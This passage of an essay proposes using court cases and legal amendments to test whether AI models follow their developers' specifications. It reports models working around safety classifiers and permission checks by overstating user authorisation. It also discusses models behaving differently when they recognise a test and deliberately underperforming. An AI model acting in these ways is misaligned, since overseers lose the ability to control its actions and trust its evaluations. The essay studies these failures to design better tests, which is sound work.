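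A model that follows the rule in some of these 100 cases and the cue in the rest would also average 95% against the verdicts, whatever the mixture, as long as its choices are unrelated to the tribunal's. Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two scores are equal on average. If the tribunal followed the rule in fewer than half of the 100 cases, the cue-follower would score higher than the rule-follower, as the mimic did in the accident example.

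Ratings can have the same effect. If raters prefer the compliant answer only half the time when a flattering answer conflicts with the specification, training on their ratings does not favor compliance in those cases. In the haiku conversation, a user who wanted three poems might well rate three poems higher.

However, the 100 cases are not a sufficient test alone, because a model that always did the opposite of what the cue suggested would also get them all right. It would get the other 900 wrong, so a tester should report both scores.

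The tribunal was inconsistent, so its verdicts can't establish what the rule requires in the 100 cases. With a filing deadline, however, a lawyer can work this out by counting the days.

### Amendments as natural experiments

When a legislature changes one condition of a rule, researchers get a natural experiment, meaning a change they didn't arrange but can study as if they had. Suppose the legislature extends the deadline for wage claims from 90 days to 180. An employee who was owed money and filed on day 120 would lose under the old rule and win under the new one. The correct answer would stay the same for claims filed within 90 days or after 180.

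| Claim filed on | Under the 90-day limit | Under the 180-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Allow | Allow |
| Day 120 | Refuse | Allow |
| Day 200 | Refuse | Refuse |

A tester gives the model each case twice, once with each version of the law. If the model refuses the claim from day 120 both times, even though the new law allows it, it may be relying on the old rule from memory. If it allows the claim from day 200 under the new law, when that claim is still too late, it may have learned only that the law became more generous. A model that applies the new time limit changes its answer only for the claim from day 120.

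Testers can invent amendments, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues did with the US tax code. Real amendments, unlike invented ones, come with court decisions that show how judges understood the change, including whether it covered disputes that had already begun. A researcher could start with the cases that Kang and colleagues excluded from JurisMM because the articles had changed.

Success rates before and after the amendment are better compared separately for claims filed between days 91 and 180, which the amendment affects, and claims filed within 90 days, which it doesn't. The overall rate would be misleading because a longer deadline also changes who files. If the success rate rose from 2% to 60% in the first group and from 70% to 75% in the second, the five-point rise in the second group would suggest that something else changed too, such as the kinds of employer involved.

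Specifications also have dated versions. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*) and reorganised it around five values on 29 October (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's adherence test changes along with the specification. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that older models might score lower partly because OpenAI changed the rules after training them. Grading each model against the version that applied when it was trained would help distinguish better adherence from a change in the rules.

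It can also be hard to tell what an amendment to a specification changed, and no court exists to decide which reading is correct. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, the highest level of authority, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. If a user told an agent not to mention which other files it altered, the right response might differ between the two versions, which would make such a conversation a good changed-rule test. But Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

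Timing is another difficulty, because a court has to apply an amendment once it takes effect, but a model may need new training first. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the October version of the company's model guidelines at publication. Testers could put the relevant clause in the prompt, so that a wrong answer couldn't be blamed on outdated training.

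### Judging a case and obeying a rule

One objection to using court cases is that deciding someone else's case is different from obeying a rule oneself. A judge who applies the law of theft correctly can still steal, and a model might give the right verdict on every wage claim filed late and then ignore a deadline its developer set for it.

This is a good objection to treating a legal score as a measure of adherence, but following a specification often requires a model to judge other people's situations. A bank's assistant can't obey the rule about account details unless it can tell whether a customer has passed the identity check. Caputo would go further, since he argues that models already act like judges when they interpret instructions and choose between courses of action.

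Testers can also turn the cases into tasks. Instead of deciding the wage claim, the model could run the tribunal's inbox, with instructions to register only claims filed within 90 days. A lawyer then writes that a late claim is urgent and asks the model to register it. The facts and the rule are the same, but the model now has to follow the rule in its own actions. If a model decided 98% of late claims correctly as a judge but registered 20% of them as a clerk, its error rate would rise from 2% to 20%, and that 18-point gap would show how far its behaviour falls short of its knowledge.

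The clerk's task also helps with a related objection, that a model may be able to apply a rule but not tend to do so unless asked. Kolt and colleagues want tests to measure what systems tend to do as well as what they can do. To measure that tendency, testers could give the model the rule at the start, fill the inbox with other work, and see whether it still checks the dates of later claims. Failure on the original legal question would still be informative, because a model that miscounts the days when asked directly can't be relied on to enforce the deadline unprompted.

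A test of this size would still miss rare failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. But internal monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds and some even rarer problems together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

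Results from law also may not carry over to specifications. Models are trained on a great deal of text about statutes and the consequences of breaking them, and on much less about any one developer's rules. Researchers could run the same models on a legal test set and an adherence test, then check whether models that follow the rules in one also follow them in the other, after controlling for general ability. If the results were unrelated, the legal test set would be useful mainly as a template for designing adherence tests.

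### Rules without a single answer

Specifications, like the law, contain vague rules. Chan notes that it is easier to check whether a model ever generates a forbidden kind of content than whether it balanced two competing principles well.

Court records help locate the vague parts of a rule. If lawyers agree on a case, testers can score the model's answer as right or wrong. If lawyers disagree, the court split, or an appeal court reversed the decision, testers can check whether the model's confidence reflects that uncertainty. For example, if three out of five lawyers would allow a claim, a model that is 60% confident in allowing it is closer to their opinion than one that is 99% confident.

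If a test scored only the clear cases and skipped every clause on which readers disagreed, a developer could improve its score by making difficult clauses vague. Chan worries that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. Testers could discourage this by also reporting what share of clauses were clear enough to score, so that readers could see if a score of 98% covered only 40% of the specification.

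### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered better to its constitution than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also stated significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. Some of its improvement could therefore come from recognising tests. OpenAI's October specification addresses part of the problem by instructing models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a situation looks like an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. But a test can't easily show whether a model follows that instruction outside tests.

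A model's recognizing that it is being tested matters less when the question is whether it can apply a rule. Knowing that a wage case is part of a test doesn't reveal whether the employee filed in time. Both versions of an edited case look equally artificial, so a model still has to use the date to answer both correctly. The main dangers are that the model has seen the answers before or that it deliberately does badly. Testers can reduce the first danger by using pending cases.

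The clerk's task is more vulnerable to a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. Such a model could refuse every late claim in the test and still register late claims in a real office. Genuine filings, with their spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, would make the test harder to recognise. Testers would also need to compare the results with records of the model's work in real offices, using the date on each claim to check whether the model had enforced the deadline.
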